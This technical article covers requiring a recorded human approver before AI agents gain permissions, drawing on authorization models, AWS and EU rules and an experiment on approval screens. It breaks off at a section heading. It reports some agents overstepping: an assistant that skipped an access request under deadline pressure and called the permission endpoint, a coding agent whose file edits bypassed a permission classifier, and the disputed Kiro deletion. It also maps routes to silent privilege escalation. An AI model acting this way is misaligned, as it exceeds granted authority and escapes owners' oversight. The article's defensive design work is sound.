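# Requiring a Recorded Human Approver Before an AI Agent Gains Permissions

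## How agents get permissions and where a human approver fits

An AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools and services. It might query a database, send a message or open a support ticket. Whether a call succeeds depends on the agent's permissions, each of which is a rule that allows one kind of action on one resource, such as reading one table. Organizations add permissions as the work requires, and some get added without anyone deciding to add them. One safeguard is an authorization rule that refuses every new permission unless the request includes a verifiable record of the person who approved it. Such a rule can run on the kind of authorization system that companies used before agents existed to decide which employees could open which files.

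*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions autonomously and act with limited human supervision toward complex goals. In the architecture it describes, the software takes in instructions, fetches more context from other resources, passes the material to a language model, may act on the result, and returns a response. It may fetch context several times within one task.

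That loop makes permissions hard to set in advance. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix the sequence of calls in code. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that an agent composes the sequence while it runs, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has read along the way. They give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. The user asked for the report without saying which method to use, and permission for one need not cover the other.

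Whoever configures an agent has to guess which permissions it will need. An agent with too few gets stuck partway through its task, and one with too many can do things nobody intended. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent only the permissions its task needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. In practice, agents run into missing permissions mid-task, and a person or system then has to decide whether to grant them.

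### How an authorization request works

Suppose Mara, an engineer, finds a wrong figure in a billing report and asks her company's reporting agent to correct it. The error is in the billing table, which Jonas owns. The agent can read the table but cannot write to it, and it needs write access for two hours to correct the figure and rerun the reports. The agent requests this access itself, and Mara, who asked only for a correct figure, may not know that the agent lacks it.

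Suppose the agent simply tries to write. Between the agent and the table stands a policy enforcement point, the component that holds up the operation, asks for a decision and carries the decision out. It sends its question to a policy decision point, which evaluates the request against the organization's policies. Keeping the two apart lets a security team change the rules without touching the application's code. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardized the messages that pass between them. In their format the enforcement point would send something like this:

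```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "reporting-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "write" },
  "resource": { "type": "table", "id": "billing" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-11-16T14:05:00Z" }
}
```

The subject, which most other systems call the principal, is whoever or whatever is trying to act. The action is the operation it is attempting, and the resource is the target of that operation. The context holds the remaining facts about the request, such as when or where it came from. The decision point returns `true` or `false`, possibly with reasons, and on `false` the enforcement point must block the operation.

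The policy language determines how the decision point reaches its answer. Cedar, a widely documented authorization policy language, has the same four parts and checks "forbid" policies first. If any of them applies to the request, the answer is Deny. If none does but a "permit" policy applies, the answer is Allow. If no policy applies, the answer is Deny. The reporting agent gets a Deny because no policy permits its request, even though none forbids it.

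In Cedar, a forbid policy overrides any permit policy, including one added later. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a user named Jane who wants to view a photo. One policy permits her any action on that photo, but another forbids everyone except the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and Jane does not own it, so her request is denied. Forbid policies are therefore useful for making human approval a condition that other rules cannot switch off.

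This arrangement has two limits. A decision point evaluates only what an enforcement point sends it, so an operation that bypasses the enforcement point also bypasses the policy. Many decision points also store no state, and Gazitt and colleagues note that such systems rely on the enforcement point to pass in every attribute the policy needs. If Jonas agreed to something in a chat message, the decision point can't take that into account unless the fact arrives with the request or is in data it can consult. The request's context is the natural place for it, since Cedar's documentation already puts similar passing facts there, such as whether the user signed in with a second factor. But the context is optional in *Authorization API 1.0*, so a request that mentions no human is still well formed.

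### What a person says yes to

People use "approval" for at least three different events, and the difference decides how much a yes is worth.

Jonas might approve a single action. The agent shows him one proposed change, such as correcting the amount on one invoice from 1,200 to 1,020, and he approves only that change. SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, works similarly. It ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation, and a separate custodian, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and executes the matching operation. Afterward, the agent can do no more than it could before, so a second correction needs a new approval.

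Or Jonas might approve a privilege grant, meaning any operation after which an agent can do something it could not do before. Here he agrees that the reporting agent may write to the billing table for two hours. His approval does not itself change the table, but if the enforcement point now sends the request above again, with the same agent, action and table, the decision point returns `true`.

Mara, for her part, gave a general consent when she first connected the agent to her account and accepted that it would work on her reports. In the vocabulary of Zhou and Zhang this is a delegation: it passes part of the user's authority to the agent, under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. The words "part of the user's authority" set the limit. Mara does not own the billing table, so her consent cannot stand in for Jonas's decision, however broadly the consent screen phrased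 it. (If that screen also handed the agent new permissions, it was a privilege grant as well, and a builder should treat it as one.)

Zhou and Zhang use "approval" both for a confirmation that permits one sensitive operation and for one that expands what the agent may do. Using one word for both is reasonable in a survey, but someone building the control needs to distinguish them because only the second changes the agent's permissions. What a valid approval must contain and who may give it are separate questions.

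### Why the grant matters most

A privilege grant turns one human decision into many machine decisions. At one write per second, which is slow for software, an agent would make 7,200 writes in two hours. Jonas would see none of them beforehand. The decision point would return an Allow for each write, and the enforcement point would properly let it through, based on that one approval. If the grant had no end date, the number of writes would have no fixed limit.

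The approver also has less information when he grants a permission than when he approves a single action. If he is approving a change to one invoice, he can compare the old amount with the new. If he is granting write access, he can judge only its purpose and limits, because the agent chooses what to write later, partly in response to text it hasn't read yet. Some of that text may come from someone who wants to misuse the access. Even if the stated purpose is to correct one figure, the agent can change others, because the permission covers the whole table.

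Requiring an approver for grants cannot replace approval of dangerous individual actions, because a single action can do far more damage than a grant. For example, one command can delete the billing table, while two hours of read access to a public price list threatens nobody. But approval of individual actions depends on control over grants. Suppose the company requires a human to approve every deletion. If the agent can acquire direct delete permission without anyone deciding on it, the agent can delete data without that approval.

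It is also more practical to have a person approve permissions than individual actions. Agents need new permissions much less often than they act, so the approver can give each request more attention. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that agents which ask too often condition people to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. If a company asked Jonas about each of 7,200 writes, he would approve them all with very little scrutiny.

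### Silent privilege growth

Silent privilege growth is an increase in what an agent can do that no authorized person decided on. The increase counts as silent even if it was logged, or if the owner would have accepted it if asked. The term also covers increases approved by someone without the authority to do so, for example if Mara approved the agent's access to Jonas's table.

Employees have always accumulated permissions in a similar way, and *Back to the Future* describes this "entitlements creep" as an old problem in identity management. The post predicts that agents will make it worse because they work faster than people, start from broad instructions, and try several paths to a goal. Even an agent with tight limits may find credentials that somebody forgot to revoke and use them to gain more access. Agents can also gain permissions through other indirect routes, or most directly by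 calling the interface that changes them.

In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published in Biometric Update in November 2026, Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who builds enterprise AI products, recounts a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests for someone else to decide. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, with no instruction to do so and no attacker involved, the assistant skipped the request and called the permission endpoint, the interface through which the application changes who has access.

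This single anecdote is weak evidence. Vuppala doesn't name the model, give the number of runs or report whether the call succeeded, so the test doesn't show how often agents behave this way. The access would also have gone to a person, so the case is close to silent privilege growth but not quite an example of it, though an agent whose credentials work at such an endpoint might be able to request access for itself. The episode does show that ordinary office pressure can be enough to prompt such a call, and a control that looks only for malicious instructions would not have caught it.

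In the design Vuppala recommends, the application identifies the caller as the agent and refuses the change, whether the agent made the call because of a deadline, a misleading document or its own reasoning. This works only if the application can tell the agent from an administrator. Often it can't, because the quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a shared administrator account.

To illustrate the problem, he describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a customer dashboard. If the assistant uses the shared account, the principal in the authorization request is the administrator account, the action is a change of permissions, and the resource is the dashboard. Administrators may change permissions, so the decision point correctly applies its rules and returns Allow. The log records the same facts. It may show that Emily's account received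 access, but not that Emily asked for it, that an agent made the call, or that anyone agreed to it. The change would therefore look legitimate to an investigator who read the log months later.

The requester and the approver are missing from that log for different reasons. The requester is missing because everyone who uses the shared account appears under one name. NIST's remedy in *Back to the Future* is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, which would identify the requester again. The approver is missing because the request didn't have to name one. Even with a separate identity for every agent, the log would read "reporting agent gained write access to billing", and nobody could tell from it whether Jonas had agreed.

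Public bodies have begun to describe both problems. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks of agents when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies in May. Booth and colleagues had asked in February how to tie an agent's actions to human authorization, and their paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed in October with ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets say that people should be able to trace an agent's actions to whoever launched it and that humans should be involved when the stakes rise, and NIST concedes that current standards do not yet fully meet every tenet. In the billing case, tracing the agent to whoever launched it would lead to Mara, but the decision about the table is Jonas's to make.

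## Finding every way an agent's permissions can grow

Jonas can decide only on requests he receives. Suppose the company requires his approval whenever someone calls the interface that grants access to the billing table, but lets managers add members to groups that can already write to the table. A manager could then give the reporting agent write access by adding it to one of those groups, without Jonas knowing. Anyone building an approver requirement therefore needs a list of every operation that can expand an agent's permissions, including those not labeled as grants.

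### Direct and indirect routes

An agent can gain a permission directly, through a call whose only purpose is to grant it, such as one that gives the reporting agent write access to billing. A builder can usually find these calls in the authorization system's documentation.

Permissions gained through groups and roles are harder to find. Companies often attach permissions to a group or role, so an agent that joins receives all of them at once. An agent that is already a member also gains any permissions added later. Jonas might give a "finance tools" group write access to billing so that two colleagues can use it, without realizing that the reporting agent is a member and without deciding whether it should have that access. Where a policy tests an attribute, such as a person's department or a server's tag, changing the attribute can also give an agent new permissions.

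An agent can also use permissions that belong to someone else. If it can create a key for a service account, it can act as that account without any change to its own entry in the permission system. An agent that runs on a user's credentials gains permissions whenever the user does. Michael Scott, security chief at the software company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that the first thing he checks in an audit is whether the agent has its own identity or works with the user's permissions.

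Delegation passes authority from one agent to another. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires each delegation along a chain to narrow what the next agent may do, a property known as attenuation. Without it, a sub-agent might start with all the credentials of the machine it runs on. An agent can also accumulate authority from several people. If the reporting agent works for both Mara and Jonas and holds both sets of permissions at once, Mara can change Jonas's table by asking the agent to do it.

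Many changes to an agent's own setup are harmless and need to be separated from those that grant privileges. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, distinguish an agent's competence (what it can plan), its affordances (what actions its tools let it express) and its authority (what the surrounding systems will permit). A better model raises competence and a new tool adds an affordance, but neither is a privilege grant unless authority also grows. For example, the reporting agent gains no privileges when it is connected to a charting tool that runs with the agent's existing permissions. It does gain them when connected to a tool that logs into the billing database under the tool's own account, even though nobody changed the table's permissions.

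An agent that can edit the file containing its permission settings can also grant itself permissions through an ordinary file edit. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In that test, the agent made 36.8% of its state-changing actions through file edits, which bypassed the classifier that should have checked them.

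An "always allow" setting is easy to overlook because it starts as approval of a single action. Suppose Jonas approves a correction to one invoice and ticks a box so that the software won't ask again. The agent now has a standing permission, and its scope depends on how the software generalizes from that one invoice. It might cover all invoices or every write to the database table.

Permissions can grow without an attacker, and even without any action by the agent. Tallam describes "internal drift", in which teams change members, relationship records go out of date, and someone updates an agent's configuration without reviewing the agent's permissions. So the list has to include operations by administrators and synchronization scripts.

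### The access matrix and the safety question

Even a complete list does not show which operations combine. An agent may be allowed to take two steps that are each harmless alone but together give it write access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), and researchers still use their formulation.

Their model is a table called the access matrix, with a row for every subject (a user, a process, an agent) and a column for every object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are also objects, so the matrix can record that one agent controls another. Rights change only through a fixed set of commands. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a short sequence of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

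A policy decision point checks whether a subject has a right in the current matrix, while the safety question covers every matrix that the commands could produce from it. In the paper's terms, a command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that lacked it, and a starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands ends in such a leak. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to agents whose permissions combine across organizations.

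Under the literal definition of safety, almost every useful system is unsafe, because owners can share what they own. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend running the test only after deleting from the matrix the "reliable" subjects, who could pass the right on but can be trusted not to. For an approver requirement, this means deleting Jonas and every other legitimate approver. Any write access the agent can still gain would be silent privilege growth.

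No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next, rights stand for the symbols, and commands reproduce the machine's moves. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

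Restricting the commands changes the answer. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarizes two later results by Harrison and Ruzzo, which the table lists with the original ones.

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Harrison and colleagues |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes, but probably slowly if it must handle any set of commands | Harrison and colleagues |
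| No command creates a subject or object | Yes, but probably in exponential time | Harrison and colleagues |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command makes up to two tests | No | Bishop |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command makes one test | Yes | Bishop |

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected an error in the proof that places the single-operation case in a known complexity class, without changing the result. They also proved that the question stays undecidable when asked about a particular subject, object and right. A builder would ask this version, for example whether the reporting agent can ever write to the billing table.

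Harrison and colleagues stress that their theorem leaves open whether someone can decide safety for a given system. They compare this to programming languages, where no general test can tell whether a grammar is ambiguous, but designers use restricted grammars that they can check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) takes the same approach, using a finite, registered set of ways to convert one resource into another and an outer limit that a program can always check.

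### Rights acquired without the owner's grant

The take-grant model is more restricted, and a program can answer its safety questions in time proportional to the size of the system. The model draws subjects and objects as points, and rights as labeled arrows between them. If the agent has the "take" right over something, it can acquire any right that thing holds. If it has the "grant" right over something, it can give that thing any right it holds itself. The model's other two rules let a subject create new points and remove rights.

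*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines stealing as acquiring a right without any of its original holders granting it. By Snyder's theorem, an active subject such as an agent can steal a right when it lacks that right, someone else holds it, and the agent can acquire "take" over that holder.

Suppose Jonas lets the reporting agent use a credential store because it needs one key. The store also contains a login token for Jonas's own account. In the model, the agent has "take" over the store, the store has "take" over Jonas, and Jonas has write access to the billing table. The agent takes the token from the store, then uses Jonas's account to take write access to the billing table. Jonas never granted anyone write access, and a review of the grants on the billing table would find nothing unusual. Although he helped by opening the store, Snyder deliberately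 counts such cases as theft because someone can trick an owner into helping. Access to the credential store therefore belongs on a builder's list of privilege grants, even if someone requests it as read access.

Real authorization systems have many rules that the model lacks, such as time conditions, so the fast test applies only to a simplified map of a company's permissions. Such a map is still good for finding chains like this one.

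### A limit that needs no search

A builder can avoid searching through possible sequences of operations by proving only a limit on the permissions an agent can gain without a human. The builder chooses a fixed set of permissions, B, that contains everything the agent holds now. If every rule that could add a permission outside B requires a human act that the agent cannot perform, then no sequence of operations without that act can give the agent a permission outside B, however long the sequence is. This is because the first step that added such a permission would require the human act.

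This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because the builder checks the rules one at a time and rejects some systems that would have been safe. The theorem rules out an algorithm that classifies every system correctly.

Zhang and Zhang prove a similar bound for agents that change after deployment. For an action *a* in state *S*, they write Eff(*S*, *a*) for the effects it really has and Req(*a*) for the effects that an external monitor has verified as requested. With *P* as the permissions now active, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

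Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

Each link depends on an assumption. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. The verified request must cover everything the action does, which stops being true if an updated tool sends a copy of the data elsewhere during what looks like a simple read. Delegated authority must stay within B. Requiring an approver adds a practical condition, that the agent must not be able to approve requests itself. This condition is easy to break, for example if the agent runs in Jonas's browser session and can press the approval button.

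### Working through a small matrix

Suppose the company lets the reporting agent manage the members of a "billing editors" group because adding new colleagues is tedious. Jonas owns both the table and the group.

| Subject | Rights over billing table | Rights over billing editors |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting agent | read | manage |
| Billing editors | write | none |
| Jonas | own, write | own |

Three commands can change the matrix:

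```text
add_member(x, y, group)
    if x has "manage" on group
    then give y "member" on group

use_group(y, group, table)
    if y has "member" on group and group has "write" on table
    then give y "write" on table

grant_write(x, y, table)
    if x has "own" on table
    then give y "write" on table
```

Each command performs one operation, and none deletes or creates anything. A builder can therefore find everything the agent can reach by repeatedly running every command that applies until nothing changes.

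We first delete Jonas, since he may legitimately grant access. In the first round, `grant_write` cannot run because no remaining subject owns the table, but the agent can call `add_member` to add itself to the group. In the second round, `use_group` gives it write access to the table. The third round adds nothing to the agent's row, which now contains "read, write" for the table and "manage, member" for the group. The agent gained write access without anyone calling `grant_write`, so a rule that guarded only that command would have missed it.

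Now add the approver condition. The model can represent an approval as another right, which only the group's owner can enter:

```text
approve(x, y, group)
    if x has "own" on group
    then give y "approved" on group

add_member(x, y, group)
    if x has "manage" on group and y has "approved" on group
    then give y "member" on group
```

Without Jonas, nobody owns the group, so nobody can run `approve`. The agent can't become a member or gain permissions through `use_group`, so its row stays at "read" and "manage". If Jonas returns and approves the membership, write access follows as before. The approver therefore needs to know that approving the membership also approves write access to billing, along with any other permissions the group has or later receives.

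The approval condition must apply to every new group member, not only when the agent adds itself. Otherwise, an agent that can create sub-agents can create a helper, add it to the group and have it write to the table, all without changing the agent's own row. The builder should also count the permissions of anything the agent controls as the agent's own.

Creating a helper also takes two operations, one to create the subject and one to record who controls it, so the system is no longer in the single-operation class for which a general algorithm exists. Checking individual rules still works, because a new helper starts with no rights over billing and can gain them only through commands that now depend on Jonas.

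### Sorting operations into three classes

Jonas would soon stop paying close attention if he were asked about every operation on the list, so a builder has to decide which ones to ask him about. AWS Systems Manager, Amazon's service for administering servers, has a useful scheme for temporary access to servers, which AWS calls nodes. *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* describes auto-approval policies, which name the nodes that users can connect to immediately, and manual approval policies, which set how many approvals a request needs and at how many levels. AWS also has a deny-access policy.

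The service evaluates deny-access policies first, then auto-approval policies, then manual approval policies, according to AWS's *Create approval policies for your nodes*. When more than one manual policy covers a node, the most specific one applies. For example, if a general policy requires one approval for all nodes and another requires two for nodes tagged "Demo", a request for a Demo node needs two approvals.

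Despite its name, a "deny-access" policy blocks only automatic approval, so a request for a production server it covers can still go to a person. To forbid access altogether, an administrator can use IAM, AWS's general permission system, to control who may submit requests, or can leave the server without any approval policy. Users cannot request access to a server with no approval policy, according to an answer in the AWS forum thread *just in time node access not prompting for approval*. But if a colleague later writes a manual approval policy for all servers, people can request that one too. A builder who wants to keep a permission unavailable should therefore prohibit it explicitly.

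AWS's *Statement structure and built-in operators for auto-approval and deny-access policies* describes a schema that accepts only users from AWS's identity store as principals, so a builder would copy the scheme for agents without necessarily using the product. The policies can also depend on tags such as "Production" and "Development". Anyone who can change a server's tag may be able to move it from manual to automatic approval, so editing a tag can itself grant privileges.

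For the reporting agent, the sorting might come out like this:

| Operation | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get read access to a public price list | Automatic | The list's owner accepts this in advance |
| Create a sub-agent with a subset of the agent's permissions | Automatic | The agent's total reach does not grow |
| Get write access to billing for two hours | Approver required | Jonas owns the table |
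| Add an agent to a group, or add permissions to a group that contains one | Approver required | The agent gains the group's permissions |
| Connect a tool that has its own credentials | Approver required | The agent can act through the tool's account |
| Save an "always allow" rule | Approver required | One approval becomes a standing grant |
| Change a tag or attribute that a policy tests | Approver required | The change can open access |
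| Edit the approver requirement or create an approver account | Forbidden to agents | The agent could then approve itself |

An automatic grant is not silent growth if the resource's owner wrote or accepted the policy behind it, because the owner decided on that kind of grant in advance. If Mara puts billing access in the automatic class without the owner's agreement, the agent's access grows silently every time the policy applies.

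*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and bars agents from even starting a workflow in which several people approve a risky operation. The paper justifies this with the principle that agents should never authorize themselves, but an agent that asks other people to decide has not authorized anything. A better reason would be that the ban stops agents from flooding approvers with risky requests. However, a person then has to notice when the workflow is needed and start it.

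### Permission ceilings

A permission ceiling is the largest set of permissions an agent can hold. In the design by Zhang and Zhang, the software that runs the agent (the runtime) proposes which permissions should be active, and an external monitor keeps only those within the ceiling. If the reporting agent's ceiling includes billing but not payroll, the agent can't gain access to payroll even if a hurried approver says yes. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling.

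Approving each grant does not provide that protection. An approver can make a mistake, and individually reasonable grants can add up to far more access than anyone would have approved at once, especially if old grants never expire.

A ceiling has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't control how permissions grow beneath it. An agent that works for months on varied tasks needs a high ceiling, and its permissions may grow to that limit without anyone deciding that the current task requires them. Zhang and Zhang let active permissions expand within the ceiling when evidence, such as passed tests, supports it. But if the agent can produce that evidence itself, they note, the ceiling is still the only firm guarantee. They say a tighter guarantee requires something the agent's session cannot supply, such as a fresh human countersignature. A human approver therefore complements the ceiling by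 deciding how much of the permitted total the agent gets now.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes another way to control how an agent gains permissions below a ceiling. The agent starts with a small baseline and can acquire more within limits set by the owner, at a price that rises with the power of the permission and with repeated requests. The agent's planning component sees the prices, so it can choose a cheaper route or give up permissions it no longer needs. The paper illustrates the concept and sets out a research agenda, but does not present a tested system. An agent that misjudges its task could also still pay the price and get the permission.

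Both controls miss two problems. First, information can move without any change in permissions. In Bishop's extension of the take-grant model, an agent that isn't allowed to read payroll can still learn its contents if a second agent reads payroll and writes to a folder that the first can open. Second, the agent itself can change while its permissions stay the same. Someone might replace its model, or it might store a misleading document as a lasting instruction. Zhang and Zhang propose attaching to each grant a list of changes after which it remains valid. Any other change would suspend the grant so that the person who trusted the earlier agent can review it.

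In practice, the simplest limit on an agent's permissions is the user's own permissions. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which scientists' coding agents run under the user's identity and cannot exceed the user's privileges, with approval controls on actions that change something. Its case studies show the mechanisms working as designed, but they were not intended to measure how well the mechanisms limit harm. The limit seems sensible for a scientist with an ordinary account, but it restrains an administrator's agent very little because the administrator's own permissions are so broad.

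### The Kiro outage

A disputed incident at Amazon shows what can go wrong when an agent inherits its operator's permissions. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in February 2026 that part of Amazon Web Services went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. The tool reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon told Reuters that the event interrupted a single service used for cost management.

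Amazon also rejected the explanation. It blamed the outage on user error and called AI's involvement a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The same article quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, and that it had its operator's permissions.

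The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but their accounts of the permissions are compatible. Kiro could delete the environment because the engineer could. If the excess access was already in place, as Amazon's account implies, a rule that checked only Kiro's own requests for new permissions might never have run. A separate identity for Kiro, with maximum permissions that excluded deleting live environments, would have blocked the deletion whatever the engineer's account allowed. Requiring approval for the deletion itself could also have stopped it, if the operator's permissions did not let Kiro bypass the check. Kiro had gained its permissions earlier, when someone gave the engineer too much access and someone let Kiro run with that access.

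## Deciding what counts as an approval and who may give it

An approval reaches the authorization system as data. If a request arrives with "approved by Jonas" in its context, the decision point can't determine from those words whether Jonas or the reporting agent wrote them, or whether Jonas was looking at this request if he did. A builder has to decide which facts must hold before the system treats a grant as approved.

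In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), an early survey of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access. An approval requirement is such a rule, and it gives someone an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. If people can satisfy the requirement without anyone making that judgment, it only adds a delay.

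Seven tests determine whether that judgment took place. Five of them follow requirements that *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets for approving single actions by agents, such as sending an email. These requirements also apply to privilege grants because a grant is itself an action, whose details are the agent, the permission, the resource and the end time. The paper's model has only one user, on whose behalf the agent acts, so it doesn't address which employee may approve. A company needs two more tests for that, and they come first.

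### Who is approving

The approver must be a person whom the system has authenticated. A chat message under Jonas's name doesn't count if nothing ties it to his account. An approval from the service account "billing-approvals" doesn't count either, since a script can use the account with nobody watching. The same applies to a decision by a language model that reviews requests. A company may still want model reviewers to reduce the workload, but it should not record their decisions as human approvals.

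The approver must also have authority over the resource. If Jonas owns the billing table, Mara's approval of write access to it fails, even if she signs in with the strongest method the company offers. The system should look up the owner in a register that neither the agent nor the requester can edit, and ignore any ownership claim in the request.

An approver's authority can lapse between the decision and the grant, so the system should check it at both points. In the design Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, the service that changes permissions checks, before doing so, that the approver still has authority over the dashboard and that Emily is still allowed to see it. If she no longer works on that customer's account, the workflow pauses for review.

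Groups make it harder to establish who may approve access. If the "billing editors" group can also open the payroll folder, both Jonas and the folder's owner must approve adding the reporting agent to the group.

The approver must not be the requester, and the agent must not be able to produce the approval. In the billing case, the agent files the request, but Mara's task prompted it, so the system should count both the agent and Mara as requesters. If it counted only the agent, Mara could have an agent request whatever she wanted and then approve the request herself.

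To determine what an agent can produce, Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything the agent controls. That includes its memory, its tools, the machine it runs on, any credentials stored there, and every channel it reads or writes, including its chat with the user. An approval counts only if such an attacker couldn't forge it or answer the approval prompt.

Passing this test depends more on where the approval happens than on how strong the method is. A passkey, which is a cryptographic key that signs data after its owner unlocks the device holding it, can pass if it is on Jonas's phone but fails if it is on the agent's own machine.

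### Linking the approval to one grant

Jonas must have approved this specific grant, including every detail that affects what the agent can do. The grant fails this test if he approved read access but the system issued write access, or if he approved two hours of access but the grant has no end date.

European payment rules solve the same problem with a requirement called dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), as amended up to 2023, covers payments that a customer confirms online with at least two elements, such as a password and a phone, which together generate an authentication code. The payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it.

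Suppose Jonas generates a code to confirm a payment of €1,020 to a paper supplier. If the amount or payee then changes, his bank must reject the code, even though it is genuine and recent. The bank must also protect the information on his screen from tampering throughout the process. If Jonas confirms several payments together, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees.

For a grant, a builder replaces the amount and payee with the agent, permission, resource and expiry time. The system computes a digest of these details, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes, and attaches the approval to it. Just before making the grant, the system recomputes the digest and refuses if the two differ.

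It is easier to link an approval to a payment than to a grant of permissions. The amount and payee determine most of what the payer can lose, but the effect of a permission may depend on facts outside the request. Suppose Jonas approves adding the agent to the "billing editors" group, but a colleague gives the group access to payroll before the system adds the agent. The details Jonas approved haven't changed, but the agent would gain more access than he agreed to. A builder can prevent this by including the group's current permissions in the digest.

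### Recent, and good for one grant

The approval must be recent, and the system must accept it only once. Suppose Jonas approved two hours of write access to a table in March, and the agent presents the same approval in June. A check for the exact grant would pass, because the agent, permission, table and duration all match. Accepting an approval once means making one grant, so the agent may write to the table thousands of times during the two hours but can't use the approval to start another two hours.

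Kodathala and colleagues require each approval to carry a one-time number and an expiry. The system must mark the approval as used in the same step that acts on it, so that two requests arriving together can't both use it. The EU regulation similarly requires a provider to accept each authentication code only once.

There is no standard figure for how recent an approval must be. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being skeptical of systems that save time by storing the result of an authority check, because the authority may change afterward. An unused approval can go out of date in the same way. Since Jonas agreed, he may have changed jobs, or Mara may have corrected the figure by hand. An hour seems more than enough for a request that takes a minute to carry out, but a request that needs several people's consent may have to stay open for a day.

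A builder also has to allow for network failures. In Vuppala's design, a caller that repeats an identical submission after a timeout gets the original tracking number back, and the system doesn't create a second request. Approval requests need to work the same way, or Jonas will get the same question twice when a reply is lost.

### What the approver saw

Jonas must see the request that the system will act on. Suppose the reporting agent describes its request as "access to fix the March report" but actually requests write access to the whole billing table. Although Jonas is the right person to approve it and the system ties his approval to the exact grant, he hasn't agreed to what the grant contains. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require trusted software to build the approval screen from the request itself. Two different requests must never produce the same screen. The agent may add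 an explanation in one area labeled as untrusted.

They also used language models as reviewers to measure how much the display matters. Fifteen models from nine vendors judged 34 requests. In 23, the agent was attempting something the user hadn't asked for, and the other 11 were harmless but looked similar. Each model saw each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, a screen built from the actual call with the agent's explanation attached, and the same screen without the explanation. Each model judged every version four times, for 6,120 decisions in total.

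| What the model reviewers saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 30% | 0% |
| Actual call, with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |

Individual models refused 13% to 52% of the harmful requests when they had only the description, and 90% to 100% when they saw the call. Removing the agent's explanation from the screen made almost no difference.

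Part of this gain follows from the design. Some descriptions left out the harmful part, and at least one harmful request had the same description, word for word, as a harmless one. No reviewer could have told those apart, so the 30% is a poor measure of the models' judgment. The 98% is more informative because it shows that the models usually noticed a problem when they could see it. They did worst, at 88%, when the agent had substituted a plausible value for the right one.

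Most of the false refusals came from a flaw in the materials. The researchers had put placeholder text where a message's content would be. The placeholder was visible on the screen but not in the agent's description, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the improvement on harmful requests, since the models would still have caught 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

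No people took part in the experiment, so its results can't show how often Jonas would notice a discrepancy. The researchers also wrote all 34 requests themselves. But the case for showing the actual request doesn't depend on the numbers, because neither a person nor a model can object to something the screen omits. The false refusals also matter for the screen's design. If the screen identifies the billing table only as "tbl_0417", Jonas may refuse a sensible request or approve one he doesn't understand, so it should show the name he knows alongside the identifier.

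### A record that others can verify

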